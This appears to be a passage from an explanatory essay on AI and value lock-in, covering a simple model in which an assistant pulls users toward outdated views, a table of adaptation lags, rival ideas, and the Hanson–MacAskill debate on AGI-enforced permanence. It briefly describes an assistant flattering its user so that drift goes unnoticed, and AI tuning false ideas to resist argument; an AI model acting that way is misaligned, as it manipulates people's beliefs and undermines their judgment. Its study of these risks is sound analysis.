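The assistant pulls the person towards its picture of them with strength α and updates that picture at speed λ. The person learns from experience at speed w. Because the picture is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls the person back towards what they used to value.

If conditions change steadily, the person ends up a constant (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind them. The table gives this lag for w = 0.05, the default in the researchers' simulations. The last column, which comes from solving the same equations for one person, shows how long the person takes to close half the gap after a sudden change.

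| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's updating speed (λ) | Steps behind steady change | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

People adapt much more slowly when they are strongly influenced by an assistant that updates slowly, and updating it faster removes most of the extra delay. People in the model may not notice the problem, because they decide how much to use the assistant by how well it agrees with them, and the two will agree if they are equally out of date. If the assistant flatters its user, any difference between their views is even harder to see.

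Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in. In one simulation, the values of a population with a strong pull were still far from the best ones for its conditions when the run ended, 120 steps after a large shock. The equations suggest that the population was recovering slowly rather than permanently stuck. The gap stays open forever only if w is zero, meaning that people learn nothing from the consequences of their values. So a changing world is a much greater threat to a mistaken belief about farming than to a belief about the afterlife. The model also assumes that there is one best set of values for any conditions, which many people would dispute.

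### New rivals

AI can invent new rivals to an established idea as well as argue against it. Suppose the strength of each idea is drawn at random from the same distribution. If an idea is the strongest of the first 1,000, there is an even chance that one of the next 1,000 will beat it. If it is the strongest of the first million, it takes another million rivals to give the same chance.

So under these assumptions no idea stays dominant forever, but each dominant idea tends to last longer than the one before. AI could speed this up by producing as many rival ideas in a year as people once produced in a century. Today's dominant ideas might then be quickly replaced by ones that would be harder to displace. A replacement would be permanent only if the supply of better rivals ran out.

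The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar possibility in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book for Overcoming Bias. In a stable world, competition between many groups might eventually settle on whichever values were best at surviving. Hanson thinks MacAskill confuses this with a very different process, in which one immortal power takes over and prevents any change. Competition could settle this way with nobody in charge, but only if conditions stopped changing, because values that suit one world may do badly in another. MacAskill thinks conditions might stop changing so much once people have invented nearly everything that can be invented, though that is probably a long way off.

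Hanson also doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, and their values still change. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing it, and it stops working properly as the systems around it change. The plan to reload an original AGI partly answers this doubt, since no city can consult an exact copy of its founders. But the original would have to judge situations its makers never imagined, much as a revived James Madison might have no idea what to say about rights for digital minds.

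### Permanence through power

The strongest scenarios for permanence depend on control more than on persuasion. An AGI could enforce a constitution for ever only if one power were dominant, or several were bound by a treaty they couldn't break, and only if there were a reliable way to stop the AGI's goals from changing. Otherwise, the constitution would again be open to challenge by rivals or to reinterpretation. MacAskill thinks separate groups could also preserve their values indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack, perhaps because they had settled different star systems. Even then, each group would have to stop its own members from changing their minds.

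In these cases, the content of the idea hardly matters, because rulers who could design the next generation's beliefs could choose almost any belief, including one that nobody would have accepted through argument. Their subjects would be impossible to persuade, but only because the rulers had made them that way. One can tell the two sources of permanence apart by asking what would happen if enforcement stopped. The Amish would probably carry on much as before, whereas Mary I's religious policy did not outlast her.

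An idea's own appeal could still matter before anyone has such control, because people who gain power will probably try to preserve what they already believe. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have influenced the very distant future by writing liberal values into a constitution. Those values have lasted in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States became the dominant power after the arrival of AGI and built its institutions on them, their long but temporary success would become permanent. By the same reasoning, a false idea that AI had tuned to resist argument could become permanent without first lasting for centuries, as long as it was popular with the few people who gained such control when they gained it.

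MacAskill and Hanson disagree about how to prevent this. MacAskill proposes a long period in which humanity stays safe, keeps many values alive and debates them before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this would mean locking in some institutions, such as protections for free speech and limits on how large any one country can become. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to limit competition between countries could also lock in its own values for everyone, and he expects values to converge much faster under such a body than without it.
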